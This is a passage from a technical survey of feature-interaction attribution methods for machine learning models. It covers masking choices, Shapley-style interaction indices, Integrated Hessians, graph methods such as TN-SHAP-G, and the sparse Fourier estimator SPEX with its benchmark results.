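With both features masked, the marginal and conditional versions average x₁x₂ over the data, which gives ρ. With x₁ kept at 1 and only x₂ masked, the marginal version averages x₂ over all rows and gets 0, while the conditional version averages x₂ over rows where x₁ is 1 and gets ρ. The same model and input therefore have an interaction of 1.8 under the marginal version and 0.2 under the conditional version. Expected Hessians with baselines from the training data follow the marginal version, with each off-diagonal cell equal to (1 + ρ)/4, a quarter of the marginal score.

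Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional versions are the same when features are independent. If the model is also linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, as x₁x₂ is, both equal the baseline version with the mean as baseline. This is why the mean would have worked so well in the experiment with four baselines.

The conditional version uses realistic inputs, but it can produce nonzero interaction scores even when the model has no interactions. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), keeping only one feature gives 1 + ρ, because a high value of one suggests a high value of the other. The pairwise difference is 2 − 2(1 + ρ) + 0 = −2ρ, or −1.6 for ρ = 0.8, even though the function is additive. For f = x₁, which does not depend on x₂, the difference is still −ρ. These scores measure how much information the two features share about the output, which can be useful but is different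 from non-additivity in the model.

Fumagalli and colleagues found the same effect in single-feature scores. They fitted a model to simulated data with four features, the fourth of which had no influence on the outcome. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gave all four about the same high single-feature score.

Correlation between features can make a global interaction score negative. In a model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative interaction between latitude and longitude, which they interpreted as redundancy. Their score measures how much the pair adds to the variance of the output beyond what each coordinate adds alone. For independent features, this quantity is itself a variance and cannot be negative, so the negative score reflects the correlation between the coordinates.

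The baseline and marginal versions suit questions about whether the model's formula combines two features, but users need to check whether the masked inputs are plausible. The conditional version suits questions about what information the features provide together. It is the hardest to compute because it requires estimating how the masked features vary for each set of kept features. The baseline version needs one model run per value of v. For the marginal version, Fumagalli and colleagues averaged over 512 rows, so a pairwise difference can take up to 2,048 runs instead of four.

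### Graphs

For molecules and other graphs, an explanation method must also specify whether masking changes the structure or only the values. In a molecule, atoms are the nodes and bonds are the edges. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node with information from its neighbours and then combines the nodes into one prediction. *TN-SHAP-G* treats each node as a feature. By default, it masks a node by replacing its values with their average over the graph and leaves all the edges in place. The alternative is to delete the node and its edges.

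The two definitions of "absent" can give different interactions for the same model and molecule. In a chain of atoms A–B–C, masking only the values of B still allows information to pass from A to C through B. Deleting B cuts the connection, so any joint effect of A and C that depends on this path disappears.

There are too many sets of nodes to run the model on all of them, so TN-SHAP-G runs it on a sample and fits a tensor network to the outputs. A tensor network is a compact formula with a small table of numbers for each node, linked to the tables of neighbouring nodes. Larger links can represent more complicated joint effects. After fitting the formula, TN-SHAP-G uses it to compute Shapley values and interaction indices without running the model again.

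In one experiment, *TN-SHAP-G* compared three baselines on 30 molecules with up to 20 atoms, using a model that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The table gives the cosine similarity between the fitted and exact scores, where 1 means they are proportional.

| Baseline for masked atoms | Single atoms | Pairs of atoms | Spread of the model's outputs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
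| Average of the molecule's atoms | 0.997 | 0.868 | 0.20 |
| All zeros | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.24 |
| All ones | 0.998 | 0.719 | 6.45 |

In each row, the exact and fitted scores used the same baseline, so the similarities measure how accurate the approximation is, not whether the three baselines lead to the same explanation. The last column is more informative about the baseline's effect, as masking with ones made the outputs vary about 30 times as much as masking with the average. None of the baselines is a realistic atom. If the values encode the type of atom, a vector of ones describes an atom of every type at once, and the average describes a mixture of types.

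Deleting nodes was harder to approximate than masking their values. On 15 molecules with up to 14 atoms, the similarity for pairs was 0.991 with masking and 0.886 with deletion, although the formula for deletion had larger links.

TN-SHAP-G works best when interactions between distant nodes pass through the nodes between them. Graph neural networks that exchange information only between neighbours tend to behave this way, but in a graph transformer any node can influence any other directly. On six molecules, the fitted formula explained only about 52% of the variance in a graph transformer's outputs, compared with more than 90% for the neighbour-based networks. The single-atom scores still had a similarity of 0.915. For protein graphs with 100 to 620 nodes, the algorithm first merged the nodes into 12 to 18 regions, much as Quickshift merges pixels.

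GraphSHAP-IQ and TN-SHAP-G both need graph data, even though the Shapley interaction index they compute works for any kind of data. GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph neural networks, relies on each node receiving information only from a limited neighbourhood. On small molecules it took 2.1 seconds per explanation, while fitting TN-SHAP-G's tensor network took 4.1 seconds. But for a molecule with 47 atoms and neighbourhoods of up to 17 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 286,782 model runs and about 15 minutes. TN-SHAP-G typically uses 500 to 2,000 runs.

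Besides nodes, a graph's features can be edges or groups of atoms, such as rings. The paper describes how to use these but does not test them.

### How far "any type of data" holds

Methods that need only the model's outputs come closest to working on any type of data. To apply the Shapley interaction index or ArchDetect to a new kind of input, the user has to specify the features and a way to remove them. The user can do this for tables, text, images and graphs.

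Gradient methods also need a continuous path from a feature being absent to it being present. An image can fade in from black. A word's vector can move gradually from the padding vector to its final value, although the vectors in between represent no word. Deleting an atom has no intermediate stage, but the user can create one by multiplying the atom's internal vector by a number between 0 and 1, as in the graph transformer experiment. This removes the atom in a different way from deleting it. The tick for Integrated Hessians therefore applies only to data that the model represents with numbers the user can vary smoothly.

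The tick for Neural Interaction Detection is even less justified. Its feed-forward networks take a fixed number of inputs, and each first-layer weight applies to one input position. This suits a table, where a column always has the same meaning. If the inputs are the words of a sentence in order, the same weight may apply to "not" in one review and "film" in the next. The user can instead give each word in the vocabulary its own input, but the network then loses the word order.

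## What does it mean to find a group of three or more features?

A score for a group of three or more features may measure an effect that arises only when all the features in the group are present, or it may also include a share of the effects of larger groups. Some methods report a large group without testing for a joint effect.

### From pairs to larger groups

In a model with three features, the pairwise difference for features 1 and 2 has one value with feature 3 kept and another with feature 3 masked. If the two values differ, feature 3 changes how the other two interact. Subtracting one from the other gives the third-order difference:

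[v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3)] − [v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)].

Repeating this step extends the formula to groups of any size. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write the result, called a discrete derivative, for a group S with the features in another set T also kept:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), summing over all subsets L of S.

The sign is positive when L is missing an even number of the group's features and negative when it is missing an odd number. A group of three features requires 8 outputs, and a group of ten requires 1,024.

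If the features in S do not interact, the model is a sum of functions that each leave out one of them. The terms in each function's discrete derivative cancel in pairs, because masking the omitted feature does not change the function's value. The model's discrete derivative is therefore zero for every T, so a non-zero value for any T proves that all the features in S interact.

With nothing else kept, the discrete derivative is the group's Möbius coefficient, a(S) = Δ_S v(∅), which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend. The Möbius coefficient of a pair is the pairwise difference with all other features masked. These coefficients add up to the model's outputs:

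v(S) = Σ a(T), summing over all subsets T of S.

A group's coefficient is therefore what remains of its output after subtracting the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it.

For f = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, the output is 1 if all three features are kept and 0 otherwise. The triple has a Möbius coefficient of 1, and every other coefficient is 0.

This result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1/2 for each feature, all eight coefficients of the same product are 1/8, including those of the single features and the pairs. Whether a prediction contains only a three-way interaction therefore depends on the model, the input and the baseline.

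### Sharing out the larger groups

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that Möbius coefficients are the only way to score every group of features under four conditions. The scores must be complete. A group must score zero if it contains a feature that the model ignores, or if varying its features has no effect while all the others stay at the baseline. Finally, adding to the model a function in which a group scores zero must not change that group's score.

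However, n features have 2ⁿ coefficients, and most users want scores only for groups of up to k features. Dropping the larger groups would break completeness. With k = 2, for example, every score for f would be zero even though the output rises from 0 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore characterise interaction methods by how they distribute the effect of a large group among smaller ones.

The four indices below have three axioms in common:

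- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two models, so are its scores.
- Symmetry: features that the model treats identically get identical scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output has no interactions.

The Shapley value is the only index that satisfies both these axioms and completeness for single features. Many indices satisfy them for larger groups, as Tsai and colleagues stress, so singling out any one index requires at least one more condition.

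### Four interaction indices

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index for groups of any size in 1999. It is a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

I(S) = Σ [|T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] · Δ_S v(T), where the sum is over all sets T that contain no features from S.

These weights come from treating the group as one player and putting it in a random order with the remaining features. T contains the features that come before the group, and each possible size of T is equally likely. For features 1 and 2 in f, feature 3 comes before the pair half the time. The pairwise difference is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so the pair's score is 1/2.

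The Banzhaf interaction index, also from Grabisch and Roubens, gives every set T the same weight:

I(S) = Σ Δ_S v(T) / 2^(n − |S|).

The pair again scores 1/2 in f, because T can only be empty or contain feature 3. The two indices differ once there are four features. In x₁x₂x₃x₄, features 1 and 2 have a non-zero difference only when 3 and 4 are both kept. The Shapley interaction index gives that case a weight of 1/3, because there are three possible set sizes and this is the only set of size 2. The Banzhaf index gives it a weight of 1/4, because it is one of four possible sets.

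In *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue for the Banzhaf index as an explanation method. Their distinguishing axiom, generalised 2-efficiency, requires that when a user merges two features into one, the merged feature's interaction with any other group equals the sum of the two features' separate interactions with that group. This suits models that split words into pieces. If "lou" and "sy" become the single feature "lousy", its interaction with "not" is the sum of the scores that "lou" and "sy" each had with "not". The Shapley interaction index lacks this property. In x₁x₂x₃x₄, merging features 3 and 4 gives the new feature a score of 1/2 with feature 1, but their separate scores with feature 1 add up to 2/3.

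Patel and colleagues also replace linearity with monotonicity, which requires a group's score to be larger in one model than in another if its discrete derivatives are at least as large in the first model for every T and larger for some T. Only the Banzhaf index satisfies these axioms together with symmetry and the requirement that the score of the set of all features equal its Möbius coefficient.

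Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, make the maximum group size k part of the definition. A group smaller than k scores its Möbius coefficient. A group of exactly k features scores

I(S) = (k/n) · Σ Δ_S v(T) / (n − 1 choose |T|), summing over all sets T outside S.

Here T contains the features that come before every member of S in a random order. With k = 2, feature 3 comes before both 1 and 2 in a third of all orders, so each pair in f scores 1/3. The three pairs add up to 1, and the single features score 0. Besides completeness, the index satisfies an axiom called interaction distribution. If an effect needs all the features of a group, none of it goes to a smaller group with fewer than k features. Groups of size k therefore receive all the effects that need more than k features. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes different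 effects in one score, and that raising k reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation.

Faith-Shap starts from prediction instead. It looks for scores E that reproduce the model's output on masked inputs as closely as possible, where the predicted output for a set T is the sum of the scores of all groups inside T. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, in *shapiq*, a software package for computing such indices, write this as minimising

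Σ μ(|T|) · [v(T) − Σ E(S)]², with μ(t) = 1 / (n − 2 choose t − 1).

The inner sum covers the groups S inside T with at most k features. The fit must be exact when everything is masked and when everything is kept, which makes the scores complete. With ten features, sets of one or nine features have a weight of 1 and sets of five have a weight of 1/70, so accuracy matters most when nearly all features are masked or nearly all are kept. Tsai and colleagues prove that only this index combines such a fit with the linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness axioms.

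For f with k = 2, the best fit gives 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each feature. It predicts −1/6 with one feature kept and 1/6 with two, where the true output is 0. Shapley-Taylor scores, used in the same way, predict 0 with one feature and 1/3 with two, and their total squared error is twice as large. However, a user might misread the best fit's −1/6 as meaning that the feature lowers the output, which no feature of f ever does at this input.

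Patel and colleagues show that the Banzhaf index is also related to fitting a polynomial. When all eight masked inputs of f have equal weight, the fit is 1/8 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4 + (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/2, in which each pair has its Banzhaf score of 1/2. This polynomial misses every output by 1/8, including the prediction, which Faith-Shap must match.

### Where the weights come from

The three averaging indices are easier to compare if one keeps each of the other features with the same probability t. *TN-SHAP-G* computes its scores using this idea, known as the multilinear extension. With this shared probability, the average pairwise difference for features 1 and 2 in f is t, the probability of keeping feature 3.

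The Banzhaf index takes the value at t = 1/2, which is 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages over t from 0 to 1 and also gives 1/2. With k = 2, the Shapley-Taylor index uses the weight 2(1 − t), which is larger when fewer other features are present, and gives ∫₀¹ 2(1 − t) · t dt = 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the Shapley-Taylor index is a Taylor series of the multilinear extension, starting from the fully masked input. The scores for groups of k features correspond to the remainder of that series, so they include everything the lower-order terms leave out.

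Integrated Hessians does something similar along the path from baseline to input. At a fraction u of the way, the second derivative of f with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, which equals u. Integrating this with the weight −u · ln u from earlier gives 1/9. Each of the nine cells in the grid is 1/9, so adding a pair's two cells gives 2/9.

### Two functions with the same scores

A second function shows what pair scores leave out. Let

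g = (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/3,

with the same input and baseline as f. It also outputs 1 when everything is kept, but each pair contributes 1/3 and there is no three-way interaction. The table gives the scores for single features and pairs, and their total over all three features and all three pairs.

| Index | f: feature | f: pair | f: total | g: feature | g: pair | g: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
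| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The Shapley-Taylor scores are identical for f and g, but masking x₃ lowers the output to 0 in f and only to 1/3 in g. One therefore could not tell from these scores whether a prediction would survive the loss of one feature.

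The other indices give f and g different scores, but they give f the same scores as some other functions. For example, (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/6 has the same Shapley interaction scores as f for features and pairs, and the same Faith-Shap scores, but masking x₃ lowers its output to 1/6. No choice of weights can prevent this, because a model of three features has eight outputs on masked inputs, while the baseline output, three feature scores and three pair scores are only seven numbers. Adding a score for the triple distinguishes f from the other two functions, since it is 1 for f and 0 for them. With more features, scores that stop at triples can still be the same for models that differ in their interactions among four features.

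### Completeness or the recursive axiom

The Shapley interaction index differs from the Shapley-Taylor index by a recursive axiom, which defines the scores of larger groups from those of smaller ones. For a pair, the interaction must equal the Shapley value of feature 1 when feature 2 is always present, minus its Shapley value when feature 2 is always absent. In f, keeping feature 2 leaves x₁x₃, where feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2, while masking feature 2 leaves 0. The pair's score is therefore 1/2, which is the amount by which feature 2 raises the contribution of feature 1.

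This reading conflicts with completeness when single features keep their Shapley values. Those values already add up to the whole change in output, so the scores of all larger groups would have to add up to zero. In f, the pair scores alone add up to 3/2. The excess grows with the size of the interacting group. In a product of ten features, all equal to 1, each of the 45 pairs has a Shapley interaction score of 1/9, so the pair scores add up to 5 for a single effect of size 1. The Shapley-Taylor score of each pair is 1/45, so those scores add up to 1.

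Dhamdhere and colleagues dropped the recursive axiom in favour of completeness, partly because they found that the Shapley interaction index amplifies interactions and sometimes gives them signs that seem wrong. Tsai and colleagues reject the recursive axiom and interaction distribution as less natural than the original Shapley axioms. They think the recursive axiom mainly serves to make the index unique, and that interaction distribution favours the largest groups too strongly.

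Janizek and colleagues write that whether the recursive axioms are preferable to completeness "seems subjective". They also use the word "subjective" for another comparison, saying that the Shapley-Taylor index does not relate interaction scores to Shapley values, whereas the rows of the Integrated Hessians grid add up to the Integrated Gradients scores. But for k = 2, each feature's Shapley value is its own Shapley-Taylor score plus half the sum of its pair scores. This is because a group R of two or more features, with Möbius coefficient a(R), contributes a(R)/|R| to each member's Shapley value and twice that amount to the sum of the member's pair scores. In f, the Shapley value is 0 + (1/3 + 1/3)/2 = 1/3.

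A complete explanation can keep the recursive meaning of pair scores, but its scores for single features are then no longer Shapley values. The index k-SII keeps the Shapley interaction scores for groups of size k and adjusts the scores of smaller groups to make the explanation complete. For k = 2, it subtracts half of each pair's score from both features in the pair. In f, each feature's Shapley value of 1/3 becomes 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, while the pairs stay at 1/2. Faith-Shap gives the same scores for f. Muschalik and colleagues note that k-SII for pairs also solves a fitting problem, with slightly different weights from Faith-Shap.

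Completeness is more useful for dividing up a prediction, for example in a chart whose bars must add up to the output. The recursive reading is more useful for asking how one feature changes the contribution of another. The choice therefore depends at least partly on the question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take a similar view and consider it unlikely that a single best method exists. They suggest indices that pass everything to groups of size k for users looking for strong interactions of that size, and methods that spread effects over all sizes for users who want a broader picture.

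### Building groups from pairs

ArchDetect avoids discrete derivatives for large groups. It scores each pair in two contexts, with all other features kept and with all of them masked:

ω₁₂ = ½ · [(difference with the others kept)² + (difference with the others masked)²].

For numerical data, it first divides each difference by the distance between input and baseline for each of the two features. Tsang and colleagues set these distances to 1 for text and images.

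Squaring prevents the differences in the two contexts from cancelling. For x₁x₂(x₃ − 1/2), again at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, the difference for features 1 and 2 is +1/2 when feature 3 is kept and −1/2 when it is masked. Their Shapley interaction score is therefore 0, but their ArchDetect score is 1/4. Squaring also removes the sign, so the ArchDetect score measures how strong an interaction is but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

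The context that keeps all the other features reveals interactions that need many features at once. If an image model recognises a cat only when an ear, a nose and fur are all present, the ear and nose don't interact when the fur is masked. The masked context matches the one in which the full framework, Archipelago, scores a group. Tsang and colleagues assume that no interaction among more than three features requires some of them to be present and others absent. For text, they reason that a placeholder such as an underscore has no meaning for other words to interact with.

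The assumption can fail when a model reacts to absence. Suppose that two warning words trigger an alert unless either of two reassuring words appears:

x₁x₂(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄).

With all four words in the text, ArchDetect finds an interaction between the warning words in the masked context and another between the reassuring words in the full context. It finds none between a warning word and a reassuring word, because each such interaction appears only when the other reassuring word is absent and the other warning word is present. ArchDetect therefore finds two separate pairs instead of one group of four. The warning words contribute 1 in total and the reassuring words contribute 0, although the model outputs 0 for both the full text and the baseline.

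After scoring the pairs, ArchDetect selects the strongest and merges any that share a feature. It merges them because an interaction among three or more features implies an interaction between every two of them. A group with a joint effect will end up together if ArchDetect finds enough of its pairs, but a merged group may have no joint effect. In the earlier example x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, ArchDetect reports the features as one group of three, but with all features at 1 and baseline 0, the third-order difference is 2 − 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Even finding all three pairs would not be enough evidence of a joint effect, because ArchDetect also reports one group of three for both f and g.

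Long chains make the problem worse. If each word in a ten-word sentence interacted only with the next, merging all the pairs would produce one group of ten. In their film-review examples, Tsang and colleagues limit this by merging only the top three pairs, which can connect at most four features. To test a merged group of three, a user could compute the third-order difference from eight model outputs, some of which ArchDetect may already have computed. A non-zero result would confirm a joint effect, but a result of zero would not rule out one that appears only when other features are present.

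Merging has a separate purpose in Archipelago. When the groups do not overlap or interact with one another, their total contributions add up to the change in output. Janizek and colleagues prove that each group's score is then its Group Shapley value, the average contribution of the group when it joins the other features as a single player. The group contributes the same amount whatever else is present, so the average equals that amount. A merged group can therefore have an accurate total contribution even when its features have no joint effect involving all of them, so the size of a group does not establish the order of an interaction.

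### Applying Integrated Gradients more than twice

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. Janizek and colleagues mentioned extending the method to groups of k features but did not pursue it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later worked out this extension, which applies Integrated Gradients k times.

Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. In f, each feature receives 1/3. Applying the method again divides each third into three, which gives the nine cells of 1/9. A third application produces 27 cells of 1/27, one for every sequence of three features, including sequences with repeats. Only six of these sequences contain all three features, so the triple gets 6/27 = 2/9. Each pair also gets 2/9, and each single feature gets 1/27. The scores are complete, but 7/9 of a pure three-way interaction is assigned to pairs and single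 features.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct this by first giving every group of up to k features its own Möbius coefficient, then applying repeated Integrated Gradients only to what is left. With k = 3, the triple in f gets the full value of 1. Integrated Hessians puts half of the x₁x₂ interaction on the diagonal, and the correction with k = 2 also fixes this.

They see the treatment of unequal features as the main advantage of gradient methods. At (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, the function x₁⁸x₂x₃ has the same outputs as f on all eight masked inputs, so every index that uses only masking gives the two functions the same scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose Sum of Powers, which passes the effects of groups larger than k to groups of size k, as the Shapley-Taylor index does, but takes the exponents into account. With k = 2, the pairs containing x₁ get 0.45 each and the remaining pair gets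 0.10, instead of 1/3 each. Whether this is better depends on the question, because the output is much more sensitive to a small change in x₁ than in x₂ or x₃, but masking any one of the three features has the same effect.

The difficulty with ReLU networks also gets worse at higher orders. Repeating the method k times requires kth derivatives, which grow roughly as β^(k − 1) near a kink that SoftPlus has smoothed. Raising β to match the original network more closely therefore makes the integrals harder to approximate, and more so for triples than for pairs.

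### Two meanings of "order"

The order of an interaction usually means the number of features in the group, but some research on neural networks uses it to mean the number of other features present when measuring a pair. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) define the m-th order interaction of two features as their average pairwise difference over all sets of exactly m other kept features. Averaging this over every m from 0 to n − 2 gives the pair's Shapley interaction index. In f, the interaction of features 1 and 2 is 0 for m = 0 and 1 for m = 1, so the average is 1/2.

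Deng and colleagues report that networks of many types represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly and middle-order ones weakly. They define the order of an interaction between two features as the number of other features kept, so a strong high-order interaction means that two features interact when most of the input is visible. It does not mean that many features interact. For example, suppose a model with 20 features contains only the interaction x₁x₂, with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0. The pair has an interaction of 1 at every order from 0 to 18, although only two features interact. If the model is instead the product of all 20 features, each equal to 1, the same pair has an interaction of 0 at every order except 18, where it is 1.

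How a pair's interaction changes with m contains information about larger groups. The interaction at m = 1 minus the interaction at m = 0 equals the average Möbius coefficient of all triples that contain the pair. In f there is only one such triple, and the difference is 1. An average of zero is harder to interpret, because positive and negative coefficients can cancel.

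## How can larger groups be found when there are too many to check?

Testing one group of three features takes only eight model outputs. What makes the search hard is the number of groups.

| Number of | 20 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 499,500 |
| Groups of three | 1,140 | 166,167,000 |
| Groups of five | 15,504 | about 8.25 trillion |
| All sets of features | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰¹ |

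The last row counts the possible masked inputs to the model, and the other rows count the scores a user might want. With 20 features, about a million runs give every value of v, which is enough to calculate any index for any group. With 1,000 features, nobody can collect all the values, and just listing the groups of five at a million per second would take more than three months. A method for long inputs therefore has to use only a tiny sample of the possible runs and avoid going through the groups one by one.

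### What pairs already cost

To score all pairs, ArchDetect needs a number of masked inputs that grows only with the square of the number of features, but for 1,000 features that is still 1,001,002 different inputs. Each of its two contexts requires one input with nothing changed, 1,000 with one feature changed and 499,500 with two changed. Tsang and colleagues describe their framework as scalable in real-world settings, which is fair for an image with 50 regions (2,552 inputs) but not for a prompt of 1,000 words.

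Integrated Hessians with 50 steps needs about 50,000 passes through the network, rather than the 50 million given by the earlier estimate of m · n², because one backward pass through a feature's gradient yields that feature's whole row of the Hessian. Even so, the method finds only interactions between pairs of features.

Sampling does not help much if it wastes model runs. In the timing test by Janizek and colleagues, the sampled Shapley interaction index would have needed about an hour per input at 500 features. This makes sense if the estimator draws its 200 random sets separately for each of the 124,750 pairs. Each sample takes four runs, so one input needs about 100 million runs. Each output is then used for only one pair, although it contains information about all of them.

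### Using each output for every group

SHAP-IQ, an estimator from 2023, avoids this waste. It starts from the fact that an interaction index is a weighted sum of outputs. Every v(T) appears in the score of every group, with a weight and a sign that depend on how T overlaps with the group. For a pair, the sign is positive if T contains both features or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general form, which for m sampled sets is

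I(S) ≈ (1/m) · Σ ± v(T) · p(S, T) / P(T),

where p(S, T) is the weight that the index gives to v(T) and P(T) is the probability of drawing T. One sample of runs now gives an estimate for every group.

These estimates can be very noisy. For example, the Shapley interaction score of features 1 and 2 in x₁x₂x₃ is ½ when all features are 1 and the baseline is 0. If all eight sets of kept features are equally likely to be drawn, a single draw gives an estimate of 4 when it keeps all three features and 0 otherwise. These estimates average ½, but their standard deviation is about 1.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 175 draws, even though the model has only eight masked inputs. Adding 10 to every output would leave the interaction unchanged but raise the standard deviation to about 40, so it helps to subtract a constant from the outputs first.

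Estimates get noisier as the group gets larger. Thies and colleagues prove that, when every set size is equally likely, the variance for a Shapley interaction among s ≥ 2 of n features is at most of the order of nˢ⁻¹/m after m runs, and that this bound is tight. Going from 10 to 100 features can thus multiply the runs needed for groups of three by 100.

Other estimators reduce the noise. SVARM-IQ sorts the possible samples into strata and averages within each. KernelSHAP-IQ fits all the scores at once by weighted least squares, which is accurate given enough runs. Least squares needs at least as many runs as unknown scores, unless one assumes something more about the model. With 1,000 features, there are 500,500 unknown scores for single features and pairs, and 166,667,500 once groups of three are included.

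The shapiq library contains all these estimators, and Thies and colleagues used it for their comparisons. Kang and colleagues point out that the library's benchmark covers only data sets with up to 20 features.

### SPEX: a model as a sum of a few parity terms

SPEX copes with longer inputs by assuming that few interactions matter and that these involve few features. Kang and colleagues apply this assumption to the Fourier representation of the value function:

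v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), summing over all sets T.

Each term changes sign whenever one feature in T switches between kept and masked. The coefficient F(T) is the average of v over all 2ⁿ masked inputs, with the sign of v flipped when an odd number of T's features are kept. Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index of T. For exclusive-or, the only non-zero coefficients are F(∅) = ½ and F({1,2}) = −½, so the index of {1,2} is 4 · (−½) = −2.

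An earlier algorithm represented the same function with Möbius coefficients and searched for a few large ones. Kang and colleagues report that this algorithm failed in practice because it amplified noise. Suppose each output has independent noise with standard deviation σ. In a model of ten features, the Möbius coefficient of the full group adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so its noise is 32σ. The Fourier coefficient averages the same outputs, so its noise is σ/32.

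The algorithm has to find the large coefficients without knowing which groups they belong to. It does so in three steps.

**Sorting coefficients into bins.** SPEX gives each feature a random code of b binary digits and prepares 2ᵇ masks, numbered in binary. A mask keeps a feature if the feature's code and the mask's number have an odd number of 1s in the same places. SPEX runs the model on these masks and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs, a quick calculation that gives 2ᵇ totals. A group's code is the sum of its features' codes, added digit by digit without carrying. Groups with the same code fall into the same bin, and each total is the sum of the coefficients in one bin. For example, if features 1, 2 and 3 have the codes 01, 10 and 11, the group of features 1 and 2 has the code 11, the same as feature 3 alone, so one total is F({1,2}) + F({3}). If only one coefficient in a bin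 is large, the total is close to that coefficient.

**Identifying the group.** The total does not show which group it came from. SPEX therefore repeats all the masks with a chosen set of features flipped, so that kept features are masked and masked features are kept. The total changes sign if the dominant group has an odd number of features in the flipped set. Flipping one feature at a time would identify the group but would take 1,000 repetitions. Flipping overlapping sets of features takes fewer. With seven features numbered 1 to 7 in binary, three flips can identify any single feature. Each flip covers the features with a 1 in one of the three digits, so feature 5, or 101, changes the sign on the flips for the first and third digits. SPEX extends this idea to groups with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. With n features, it can distinguish all groups of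 up to t features using about t · log₂ n flips, even if some of the signs are wrong.

When the decoder identifies a group, SPEX checks that the group's combined code matches the bin, estimates the coefficient and subtracts it from every bin that contains it. SPEX uses several independent sets of codes, so two coefficients that share a bin under one set usually fall into different bins under another. Subtracting one often leaves the other alone in a bin, where SPEX can decode it. SPEX repeats this until it finds nothing new.

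The terms found add up to a surrogate, a simple formula that approximates the model on masked versions of this one input. Users can convert its coefficients into Shapley, Banzhaf or Faith-Shap scores with closed-form expressions, without running the model again.

### The number of model calls

Kang and colleagues use C = 3 sets of codes, b = 8 digits and t = 5. Their approximate formula for 1,000 features gives

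C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n = 3 · 256 · 5 · 9.97 ≈ 38,300 calls.

SPEX actually needs 43,008 calls for 1,000 features. BCH codes come only in certain lengths, and the shortest that fits needs 55 flips. Together with the unflipped masks, that makes 3 · 256 · 56 calls. This is about a twenty-third of what ArchDetect needs for pairs alone, and SPEX can find groups of up to five. The number of calls rises slowly with the number of features, from 21,504 at 20 features.

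SPEX saves no model calls on short inputs. An input with 14 features has 16,384 masked versions, fewer than the 21,504 calls SPEX would make, so one could run the model on all of them and calculate every score exactly.

All the masks are fixed in advance, so the calls can run in parallel. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of calls may still be too high for large models. Setting b to 4 reduces it to 2,688 for 1,000 features, with some loss of accuracy.

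### How well the surrogate predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three text datasets. Sentiment consists of film reviews, which a DistilBERT model classified. HotpotQA has questions that require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP has questions that involve counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The features were words in Sentiment and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. For HotpotQA and DROP, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions, and the value function was the log-probability measure of how likely the model was to repeat its original answer.

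The table gives faithfulness, measured as R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The single-feature column shows the higher score from either the Banzhaf value or LIME, which fits a sparse linear model to masked outputs. The last column shows the best score among indices that go through all groups up to a chosen size, where any of them could run.

| Data | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best exhaustive index |
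|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
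| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

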